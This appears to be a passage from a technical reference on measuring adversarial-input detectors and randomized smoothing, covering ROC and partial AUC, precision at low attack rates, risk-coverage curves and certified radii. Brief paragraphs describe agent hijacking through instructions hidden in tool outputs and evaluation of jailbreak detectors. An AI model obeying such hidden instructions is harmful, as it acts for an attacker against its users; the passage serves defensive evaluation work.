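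As *RAID* (2020) explains, the right-hand side means that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The area is 50% for a random score and 100% for a perfect one. It is also the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1.

The invented classifier at the start of this reference had an FPR of 4% and a TPR of 40% at one threshold, and 11% and 75% at the other. Joining these two points to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an ROC AUC of about 83%. But 94% of that area lies at FPRs above 11%, where the system would refuse more clean inputs than most operators could accept.

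ROC AUC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019), a paper on medical tests, notes that any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the curve and its area unchanged. Researchers can therefore use AUC to compare a softmax confidence, which lies between 0 and 1, with an SVM score, which can be negative.

The measure also depends on the attack. A weak attack raises the ROC AUC of any detector that catches it, and mixing several kinds of attack can hide a failure on one of them. Tehabsim and colleagues tested jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack and found that detectors sometimes had a high ROC AUC on a family but caught few of its prompts at a low FPR. For detectors that compare prompts with stored examples, changing the examples could improve detection of one family but worsen it for others, which an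 average over all twelve might not show.

### Partial area and TPR at a fixed FPR

Two invented detectors show how ROC AUC can favour the less useful one. Detector A gives 40% of attacks a lower score than any clean input, and the rest have the same score distribution as clean inputs. Detector B scores every attack as somewhat suspicious, with scores spread evenly among those of the lowest-scoring 40% of clean inputs.

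| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 70% | 80% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 40.6% | 2.5% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 43% | 12.5% |
| TPR at 30% FPR | 58% | 75% |
| Partial AUC, FPR from 0 to 10% | 0.043 | 0.0125 |

Detector B has the larger area, but it catches more attacks only if the operator accepts an FPR above 21%. Real detectors can also have a fairly large area and a low detection rate at a strict threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, for example, had an ROC AUC of 79% on CIFAR-10 but a TPR of 21.5% at 1% FPR.

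Partial AUC measures only the part of the curve that matters to the operator. Up to a maximum FPR of β, it is

pAUC = ∫₀^β TPR d(FPR).

Dividing it by β gives the average TPR over that range, which is 43% for detector A and 12.5% for detector B. A perfect detector has a partial area of β and a random one β²/2, so the raw number is hard to read without knowing β. The statistics package *pROC* can therefore rescale it with a formula by McClish:

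standardised pAUC = ½ (1 + (pAUC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)).

A perfect detector now scores 1 and a random one 0.5, whatever the value of β. Detector A scores 0.70 and detector B 0.54. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) gives another example in which the full and partial areas rank two scores in opposite orders. *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022) describes a two-way partial area, which sets a minimum TPR as well as a maximum FPR. This excludes thresholds that refuse few clean inputs but miss too many attacks.

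An operator has to choose one threshold, and the TPR at a fixed FPR measures a detector's performance at that threshold. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors and recommended reporting at least the TPR at 1% FPR, and preferably a full ROC curve. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never rejects a clean image, or useless if it catches most attacks but also rejects many clean images.

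A similar argument comes from privacy research. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) studies attacks that try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. One well-known attack identified no training records at an FPR of 0.1%, which is worse than guessing. The paper recommends plotting ROC curves on logarithmic scales, because the range from 0 to 0.1% is too narrow to see on an ordinary plot.

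A single point on the curve is more sensitive to chance than an area. With 1,000 clean calibration inputs and a 1% target, the true FPR has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. At the low end of the invented classifier's curve, the TPR rises by ten points for each point of FPR, so an error of that size alone shifts the TPR by about three points from its expected 10%. The choice between a point and a range can also change a study's conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's comparison of CT scan readings made with and without the patient's history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

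Reporting pairs of rates also lets readers apply Tramèr's bound on robust risk. He could not derive a useful bound for some of the papers he examined because they gave only an AUC.

Whichever measure researchers use, the result depends on which clean inputs they test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that refusing noisy inputs is acceptable in some applications, while others must still classify them correctly and refuse only adversarial ones. For the second kind of application, a low FPR on sharp, well-lit test images is weak evidence that the system will rarely refuse blurred ones.

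### The effect of rare attacks

When attacks are rare, most rejections can be false alarms even at a low FPR, and neither ROC AUC nor the TPR at a fixed FPR reflects this. Precision, the share of rejected inputs that really are attacks, does. If a fraction π of all inputs are attacks,

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the precision of detectors for hijacked AI agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the text returned by its tools, such as email and payment services. One detector, which read the record of an agent's tool calls, had an ROC AUC of 87.9%. But when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

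These figures imply that the detector's FPR was about a quarter of its TPR, so its precision would have been about 80% in a test with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary sessions. Test sets often have roughly this balance. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

Changing only the share of difficult harmless sessions also moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7% at the same 2% attack rate. A reader can use the formula to recalculate precision for any attack rate only if the paper reports both TPR and FPR and the test's clean inputs resemble the operator's.

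### The risk–coverage curve

Research on ordinary mistakes usually replaces the ROC curve with the risk–coverage curve. It plots selective risk against coverage, which requires correct labels but no attacks. Sort N test inputs from the most confident answer to the least, and let R_i be the error rate among the first i. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the area under the curve as

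AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

Lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the selective risk to expect if someone picked the target coverage at random.

Like ROC AUC, AURC depends only on the order of the scores, but it weights confident errors heavily. An error on the most confident answer raises every R_i and makes R₁ 100%. With 1,000 inputs, it adds about 11 times as much to the area as an error on the 500th most confident answer.

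Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is excessive. They propose replacing selective risk with "generalised risk", which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not just accepted ones. With 1,000 answers ranked by confidence, the area under the generalised risk curve (AUGRC) gives an error on the most confident answer only twice the weight of an error on the 500th.

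The two areas can rank systems differently. In an invented example, two systems answer the same ten inputs. System P gets only its most confident answer wrong, while System Q gets its fifth, sixth and seventh most confident answers wrong.

| Measure | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 | 3 |
| AURC | 0.293 | 0.197 |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Lowest total cost if a refusal costs 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
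| Lowest total cost if a refusal costs 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

AURC ranks Q above P, although Q makes three times as many mistakes. The last two rows give the penalty for each system at its best threshold, with a wrong answer counting as 1. Q is better when the penalty for refusing is low, because the operator can refuse its six least confident answers and avoid every error, whereas no threshold can remove P's error without refusing everything. P is better when the penalty for refusing is high. AURC's emphasis on confident errors therefore suits operators who can refuse freely, and AUGRC seems a better default when the penalties are unknown.

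AUGRC is also easier to break down. For a large test set, Traub and colleagues show that

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²,

where a is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC_f is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Improving either always lowers AUGRC. AURC has no such guarantee. On CIFAR-10, it preferred one method to another that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking. A few confident errors, out of 446 in all, caused the reversal, and the images behind such errors were often ambiguous or mislabelled. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

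Another problem is that AURC is high for any inaccurate classifier, even one that ranks its answers perfectly. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which identifies molecules from mass spectra, therefore reports a relative AURC:

relative AURC = (AURC − AURC_perfect) / (AURC_random − AURC_perfect).

It is 0 for a perfect ranking and about 1 for a random one. This makes it easier to interpret, but for a given classifier it is only a shifted and rescaled AURC, so it still gives confident errors extra weight.

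In their usual form, both areas weight all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical AURCs even if one is more confident about its most harmful mistakes, and that AURC can favor the system that does more harm. In the earlier skin cancer example, a missed cancer had a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 1. Two systems might each make one error of each kind, with the two errors swapped in their confidence rankings. The system that is more confident about the missed cancer will classify that case at thresholds where the other abstains, yet both have the same AURC. Traub and colleagues' measure can avoid this problem if the evaluator weights each error in the risk by its actual harm.

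Researchers also need to state the range of coverage they used. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a comparison of scores that predict whether a language model's reasoning leads to the right answer. The original paper reported the same AURC, 0.311, for two scores and did not say which coverage levels it included. Stopping at 73.7% coverage would explain the tie, because both scores ranked the same 221 answers first. The reproduction therefore calculated the area both over full coverage and up to 73.7%. The original conclusion, that the paper's preferred score beat all the alternatives that need little compute, did not hold in either case.

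### The area under the false-positive curve

Richards and colleagues needed a measure for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a rejector refuses some groups of speakers more often than others, so they used only clean inputs and measured the area under the curve of FPR against the threshold. For a group g,

AUC_FPR(g) = ∫ FPR_g(θ) dθ,

where FPR_g(θ) is the group's FPR at threshold θ. They evaluated it at 1,000 thresholds, from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001. Lower is better, and the largest difference between groups measures how unequally the system treats them.

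When the thresholds are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the area has a simple interpretation, which follows directly from the definition. Consider a clean input with confidence s. The system refuses it at every threshold above s, a stretch of length 1 − s, so the input contributes 1 − s to the area. Averaging over all clean inputs gives

AUC_FPR = 1 − mean confidence on clean inputs.

The identity behind this is old. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) use it in *Threshold Choice Methods* to show what happens when someone picks a threshold at random. Similarly, AUC_FPR is the expected FPR at a threshold picked at random between 0 and 1.

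Three clean inputs with confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 contribute 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40, so AUC_FPR is 0.46 / 3 = 0.153. Squaring the confidences gives 0.980, 0.903 and 0.360. If the system squares the confidences of attacked inputs too, every input keeps its place in the ranking and ROC AUC stays the same, but AUC_FPR rises to 0.252. If the operator also squares the threshold, the system makes the same decisions as before.

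A calibrated network provides a reference point for AUC_FPR. Its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so its AUC_FPR equals its error rate. For example, if it is right on 95% of clean inputs, its AUC_FPR is 0.05. A network with the same accuracy can get a lower value only by being overconfident on average, which is unlikely to make it a better rejector.

### The same area for a smoothing vote

Richards and colleagues also applied AUC_FPR to randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses a statistical test to check whether the most common class has a clear lead. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least this lopsided between the top two classes if each were equally likely to get each vote. In the standard version, the system abstains when the p-value is above a threshold α.

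A higher α therefore means fewer refusals, the opposite of a threshold on confidence. The system refuses an input with p-value p at every α from 0 up to p, so the input contributes p to the area, and

AUC_FPR = mean p-value on clean inputs.

A vote of 7 to 3 has a p-value of 0.34, while a vote of 700 to 300 has a p-value of nearly zero, although the winning class has 70% of the votes in both cases. More noisy copies can thus reduce AUC_FPR almost to zero for inputs with a clear majority, without any change to the network. The improvement is real, since the classifier refuses fewer of these inputs at a given α, but AUC_FPR on clean inputs can't measure how the extra copies affect the detection of attacks.

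The area can also give the wrong impression of how a system performs at a strict threshold. With ten votes, even a unanimous result has a p-value of about 0.002. A system that always got unanimous votes would have an AUC_FPR of about 0.002, which looks excellent, but at α = 0.001 it would refuse every input.

### Comparing different systems

A low AUC_FPR doesn't show that a system catches attacks. A rejector that gives every input a confidence of 1 has an AUC_FPR of 0, but it accepts every attack at any threshold up to 1. Its ROC AUC would be 50%, no better than chance.

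The area is also a poor guide to how many clean inputs a system refuses at the threshold in use. If one system gives all clean inputs a confidence of 0.9, and another gives 80% of them 1.0 and the rest 0.5, both have an AUC_FPR of 0.1. But the first refuses nothing at θ = 0.8 and everything at θ = 0.95, while the second refuses 20% at both thresholds.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, use the same area to evaluate detectors of unfamiliar images. They call it AUFPR and average it with AUFNR, the area under the curve for missed unfamiliar images. They argue that a slightly wrong threshold does less damage when familiar and unfamiliar images have widely separated scores, and that ROC AUC can't measure this separation.

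The comparison covers two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, on networks trained with CIFAR-10. The figures below are percentages, and "missed" is the share of foreign images that the detector accepts when its threshold gives an FPR of 5%.

| Measure | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| AUFPR | 45.17 | 2.85 |
| ROC AUC, Tiny ImageNet | 99.11 | 97.38 |
| Missed, Tiny ImageNet | 4.30 | 14.11 |
| ROC AUC, house numbers (SVHN) | 89.90 | 99.06 |
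| Missed, house numbers (SVHN) | 50.92 | 4.95 |

SNGP's AUFPR is far lower, but ODIN misses fewer than a third as many Tiny ImageNet images at the same FPR. SNGP does much better on house numbers. AUFPR is the same in both cases because it is calculated only from the CIFAR-10 images. By the derivation above, it measures only the average suspicion score of those images, which is 0.45 for ODIN and 0.03 for SNGP.

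Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that transforming the scores changes their measure, and they recommend also reporting results at a fixed threshold. The argument about separation is also weaker than it looks, because a steep S-shaped function can push scores on either side of a threshold towards 0 and 1 while keeping their order. The gap then looks wider, but a threshold that is off by one place in the ranking still causes the same error. The researchers leave open whether better separation makes detectors more reliable on new kinds of images.

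The right measure depends on how the operator will choose the threshold. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with two binary classifiers. Model A has the higher ROC AUC, 0.79 compared with 0.67. The table gives the expected loss, averaged over a range of costs for the two kinds of error.

| How the operator sets the threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
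| Equal to the relative cost of the errors | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To put a chosen share of inputs in one class | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranks the inputs better, but its scores are poor as probabilities. It is the better choice only if the operator sets the threshold by choosing how many of the top-ranked inputs to flag. In that case, expected loss provably depends on ROC AUC. If thresholds are instead picked at random from the score range, expected loss equals the average distance between each score and its correct label, 0 or 1. When the two classes are clean and attacked inputs, AUC_FPR is the clean inputs' part of that average distance.

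Operators who use the quantile rule also set their threshold by rank. If their target is a 5% FPR, every system ends up close to that rate, whatever its AUC_FPR, so the useful comparison is the TPR at 5% FPR.

Only if a given threshold means the same thing in each system can AUC_FPR rank them by how often they refuse. In neural rejection, a threshold of 0.5 is the minimum support required for a class, whereas in a smoothing vote, an α of 0.5 is the tolerance for results that could be due to chance. These settings need not be equally strict, so a difference in area may reflect the scales as much as the rejectors.

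### Comparing groups under one system

Comparing groups avoids this problem because the same score and threshold apply to every group. If one group's FPR is higher at every threshold, its AUC_FPR will be higher too, and no rescaling can reverse the order. Richards and colleagues designed the measure for this comparison, which requires knowing which group each input belongs to.

The result is less clear when the groups' curves cross. Suppose the system gives everyone in group 1 a confidence of 0.8, while half of group 2 get 1.0 and the other half get 0.58. The areas are 0.20 for group 1 and 0.21 for group 2, so group 2 seems slightly worse off. Squaring the confidences changes the areas to 0.36 and 0.33, and group 1 then seems worse off. At θ = 0.7 the system refuses nobody in group 1 and half of group 2, while at θ = 0.9 it refuses all of group 1 and half of group 2. An auditor should therefore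 check each group's FPR at the threshold the operator uses, and treat the area as a summary of what could happen at other thresholds.

Equal areas don't guarantee equal protection either. A system could refuse two groups' clean commands equally often and still catch far fewer attacks on one group. A tester has to attack inputs from both groups and compare the TPRs to detect this difference.

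## How randomized smoothing abstains

Randomized smoothing runs many noisy copies of an image through an ordinary classifier and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the image can shift the vote only slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the exact limit on this shift in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improving on the weaker limits that earlier researchers had proved. The method works with any classifier, including networks too large for most other certification methods.

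### The certified radius

The noise is Gaussian. It changes each pixel value by an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Write f for the ordinary classifier, or base classifier, and η for the noise. The smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c).

Let p_A be the probability of the leading class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

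R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Suppose σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, and R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. For comparison, an ℓ2 change of 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

### Why the vote cannot change faster

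With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If an attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies centre on x + δ. The proof uses the worst possible base classifier, which gives class A 90% of the votes at x but as few as possible at x + δ.

This classifier follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also gave the best likelihood-ratio rejector. It assigns A to the points with the lowest ratio of likelihood under noise around x + δ to likelihood under noise around x. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ.

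For A to get 90% of the votes at x, the boundary must lie 1.28σ from x, a distance of 0.32. If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards it, A's share of the votes becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

A's share of the votes falls to 68.5% at d = 0.2 and to 50%, a tie, at d = 0.32. Any other base classifier that gives A 90% of the votes at x gives A at least as large a share after a move of the same length.

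p_A and p_B alone cannot justify a radius larger than R, because the worst-case classifier changes its prediction just beyond R. A real network may be robust well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier whose prediction never changes, although the theorem certifies only a tiny radius for it.

### PREDICT abstains when the vote is too close

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Their first procedure, PREDICT, returns a class without a radius:

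1. Classify n noisy copies of the image.
2. Count the votes for the two leading classes.
3. Calculate the p-value of the split between them with a two-sided binomial test.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

The chance that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. With α = 0.001 and two classes, PREDICT abstains unless the leading class gets at least 67% of 100 votes, 55.3% of 1,000 or about 51.7% of 10,000.

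The next table gives the results on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The last column follows from the others.

| Noisy copies | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 30% |

More copies raise coverage, but they also raise selective risk. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies reduces abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which 7 become wrong answers and 4 become right ones. The error level α limits the chance that the sampled vote has a different winner from a vote over infinitely many copies, not the chance that the winner is wrong.

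PREDICT therefore abstains when the votes don't clearly establish which class is ahead, not because it has detected a problem with the image. If A would get 52% of the votes on an image and B 48%, PREDICT almost always abstains with 100 copies, answers about three times in four with 10,000, and practically always answers with 100,000. If an attacker has altered an image so that the base classifier mislabels 99% of its noisy copies, PREDICT will return the wrong class even with 100 copies.

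An attacker can also cause abstentions deliberately. A change smaller than R can't alter the winner, but it can bring the vote close to a tie. In the example with p_A = 0.9, where R = 0.32, a change of 0.31 could leave A with only 52% of the votes. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear margin. For A to keep 80% of the votes, which is nearly always enough for an answer from 100 copies, the change must be at most 0.25 × (1.28 − 0.84) = 0.11. A slightly larger change might be enough to start causing abstentions.

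### CERTIFY abstains without a proven majority

The second procedure, CERTIFY, returns both a class and a radius. It estimates the leading class from a small sample, usually 100 copies, and counts that class's votes in a fresh sample, usually of 100,000. From this count it calculates L, a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α. It assumes the worst case, in which all the other votes go to a single rival. If L is above ½, CERTIFY returns the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise it abstains.

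Suppose 90% of the copies vote for A, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. With 100,000 copies, L is 0.897 and the radius is 0.316, close to the true 0.32. With 100 copies, L is only 0.775 and the radius is 0.19.

CERTIFY may still abstain when given extra copies. If three classes would get 45%, 30% and 25% of the votes, PREDICT returns the first class once it has enough copies. CERTIFY will almost always abstain because no class has a majority, even though the theorem would give a radius of 0.05. Cohen and colleagues accept these abstentions because they found that the votes against the leading class usually go mostly to one runner-up.

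The number of copies also limits the radius, because L is only α^(1/n) even when all n copies agree. With α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is 1.5σ for 100 copies, 2.5σ for 1,000, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000.

### Rejecting images with a small radius

To defend against tampering, a system can accept an answer only if its certified radius is at least some chosen value r. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call this the standard use of a certificate. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by less than r to x̂, and the system accepts x̂. Unless the certificate is one of the rare faulty ones that α allows, the smoothed classifier gives the same class everywhere within r of x̂, including at x. The accepted answer is therefore the one the clean image would have received, so the attack has not caused a new error, although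 an attack can still cause a refusal.

This protection costs many clean rejections. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how many ImageNet images a smoothed 50-layer network could certify with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 copies. The rejection and error rates below follow from their figures:

| Cut-off r | Clean images rejected | Accepted and right | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2% | 60.0% | 23.8% |
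| 0.14 | 29.9% | 56.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.25 | 35.1% | 53.6% | 17.4% |
| 0.50 | 45.4% | 47.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 41.1% | 9.7% |

Most of the rejectors in earlier sections refused between 1% and 10% of clean images. Randomized smoothing refuses 21% even with no minimum radius, because CERTIFY can't establish a majority class for them. Raising the minimum radius from 0 to 0.5 makes the system refuse another 24% of all clean images, about half of which it would have classified correctly.

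The cut-off adds some robustness. Without one, the smoothed classifier is provably right on 47.6% of images under any change of size up to 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.25, it accepts and correctly labels 53.6% of clean images, and by Tramèr's halfway-point argument, no change smaller than 0.5 can turn any of these into an accepted error. The gain is six percentage points, but an attacker can make the system refuse some of these images.

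Cohen and colleagues cite a result that limits such refusals. When an attacker moves an image, the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) can shrink by no more than the distance moved. With a cut-off of 0.25 and an attack budget of 0.25, an image whose radius is at least 0.5 will still pass, apart from sampling error. In the table, 54.6% of clean images have such a radius. Another 10.3% pass when clean but might fail after an attack.

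### What a certificate leaves open

A certified image may already be an adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the radius is a distance within which the predicted class can't change, whether or not it is right. An attacker with a large enough budget can move an image so far into the wrong class that it gets a large radius. They give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.25, every image would have a radius of 0.17, although most of the answers would be wrong.

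Cullen and colleagues conclude that only a missing certificate gives reliable information to act on. A missing certificate is a good reason not to rely on an answer, but it is weak evidence of an attack, since 35% of clean images in the table fail a cut-off of 0.25. They also advise keeping the radii secret, because an attacker who sees them knows where not to search.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers any ℓ∞ change up to 0.5/√d, where d is the number of colour values in the image. This is about 2.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.33/255, or about a third of one brightness level, for an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

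### The cost in accuracy

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but it also makes images harder to classify. This table from Cohen and colleagues gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that CERTIFY classified correctly with at least the stated radius:

| σ | Any radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 |
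| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 |

The zeros come from the cap of 3.8σ, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) gives one reason for the falling accuracy, which is that beyond a certain noise level, the smoothed classifier cannot reproduce some labellings that the base classifier could learn. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, and one class occupies an interval with another class on both sides. At σ = 0.25, if the interval is shorter than 0.34, fewer than half of an input's noisy copies land inside it, even when the input is at its centre. The smoothed classifier then never returns that class, even if the base classifier makes no errors.

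Abstentions can add to the loss of accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calculated abstention rates for the evaluations of Cohen and colleagues and found that abstentions may have reduced accuracy even more than wrong answers did. With stronger noise, noisy copies of an image can fall into more classes, which makes it harder for one class to win a majority.

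### Why the average radius can mislead

Researchers often rank smoothing methods by the average certified radius over a test set, counting wrong answers as 0. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue against this metric in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. The radius rises so steeply near p_A = 1 that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76. A training method can therefore score well by raising p_A on easy images while neglecting hard ones.

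Sun and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, newer training methods gave a higher average certified radius than plain training on noisy images, but the correct class received a majority of the votes on fewer images. A smoothed classifier with a higher average radius can therefore abstain on or misclassify more clean inputs.

The ranking can also depend on the number of copies. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes, with σ = 1. The first always returns the same class, and the second gets p_A = 0.9 for the right class on every image. The first classifier is useless, yet it has the higher average certified radius with 50 copies (0.565 to 0.544) and with 200 (0.913 to 0.909), though not with 100 (0.750 to 0.756). They recommend publishing the distribution of p_A instead, from which a reader can work out the accuracy at any radius cut-off.

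### Four controls

An operator can adjust a smoothed classifier in four ways:

| Control | Benefit of raising it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | Larger certified radii | Lower accuracy |
| Error level α | Fewer abstentions | More answers that differ from g(x), or more faulty certificates |
| Number of copies n | Fewer abstentions, larger radii | More computing |
| Radius cut-off r | Protection against larger changes | More clean rejections |

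The noise level is the hardest to change, because the base classifier works best at the noise level it was trained on. The other three can change at any time.

The error level α has a modest effect. With 100 copies and two classes, raising α from 0.001 to 0.05 lowers the number of votes PREDICT requires from 67 to 61. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy wasn't very sensitive to α either. α is the only control that varies in AUC_FPR, the mean p-value on clean inputs.

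The only drawback of adding copies is the extra computation. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use smoothing for another purpose, to stop an observer from inferring private details of an input from the model's answer. They found that more copies at the same noise level improved both privacy and accuracy.

### Reducing the number of copies

Randomized smoothing takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics processor to certify an ImageNet image. PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Cullen and colleagues note that an operator can spread the copies over many processors, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

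Fixing the number of copies in advance wastes computation on clear cases. Stopping early with an ordinary confidence bound is unsafe, because each additional check of the votes is another chance of error. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every copy. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain p_A.

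In one version, an imaginary gambler bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p_A had a particular value. If the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1/α, or 1,000 for α = 0.001, the method rules that value out. It can test all values of p_A this way at the same time.

This suits a rule with a radius cut-off, which only requires checking whether p_A is above Φ(r/σ). For σ = 1 and r = 0.5, that value is 0.69, and sampling can stop once the interval is entirely above or below it. On CIFAR-10, a decision at this cut-off took 531 copies on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At r = 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623.

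Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a check that takes much less computation. They add noise to the image once and test whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled clean images and choose the lowest value at which images that lack a certificate rarely pass the check.

An attack could raise the approval rate, so they tighten the limit by the largest shift that smoothing permits. With σ = 0.5, a 5% limit on false approvals becomes 2.7% during calibration for r = 0.14 and 0.4% for r = 0.5. This explains why the check becomes so strict at larger cut-offs:

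| Cut-off r | Clean images rejected, full certificate | Clean images rejected, cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 29.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.25 | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| 0.50 | 45.4% | 71.0% |

The check reduces the number of runs through the network from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 determine the class. Running the full certificate only on images that fail the check reduces rejections at r = 0.14 to 27.6% and takes an average of 829 runs.

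The check that takes less compute has a weaker guarantee. On average over images and calibration sets, up to 5% of inputs may get an accepted answer that an attack has changed. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume the attacker cannot control which clean images arrive. An attacker who could choose them might concentrate on those the check wrongly approves.

Other researchers try to predict the vote. *RRISE* (2026) uses a second model to estimate the class probabilities, then converts them into conservative radii with conformal calibration. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which also aims to speed up certification, cites work that found relatively few copies can give useful certificates. This is consistent with the cap on the radius, since 100 unanimous copies are enough for a radius of 1.5σ.

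### Smoothing combined with selection or rejection

A system can send an image that it can't certify to a more accurate ordinary network instead of refusing it. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) does this with a system called ACES, whose selector is itself a smoothed classifier. Each noisy copy of the image counts as a vote for the certified model if the entropy of that model's output is below a limit, and for the ordinary network otherwise.

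If the selector clearly chooses the certified model, ACES returns that model's answer. The radius is the smaller of the selector's and the model's, so an input change within it cannot alter the choice of model or the answer. If the selector clearly chooses the ordinary network, ACES returns that network's answer without a guarantee. If the selector's vote is too close, ACES returns the class both models predict, or abstains if they disagree.

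The entropy limit sets the balance on ImageNet, here with σ = 0.5:

| Entropy limit | Clean accuracy | Right and certified at radius 1 | Images sent to the certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 78.0% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 42.2% | 100% |

At a limit of 0.1, the system loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy and certifies correct answers on 28.2% of images. The other answers may be easy to attack, so users need to see which answers are certified.

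Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, add the noise to the network's features instead of the image. Only the last layers then run for each noisy copy, so 100 copies add about 2% to the computing time. The system rejects the image if the leading class's share of the votes is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that no more than 10% of the clean test images were rejected despite being classified correctly.

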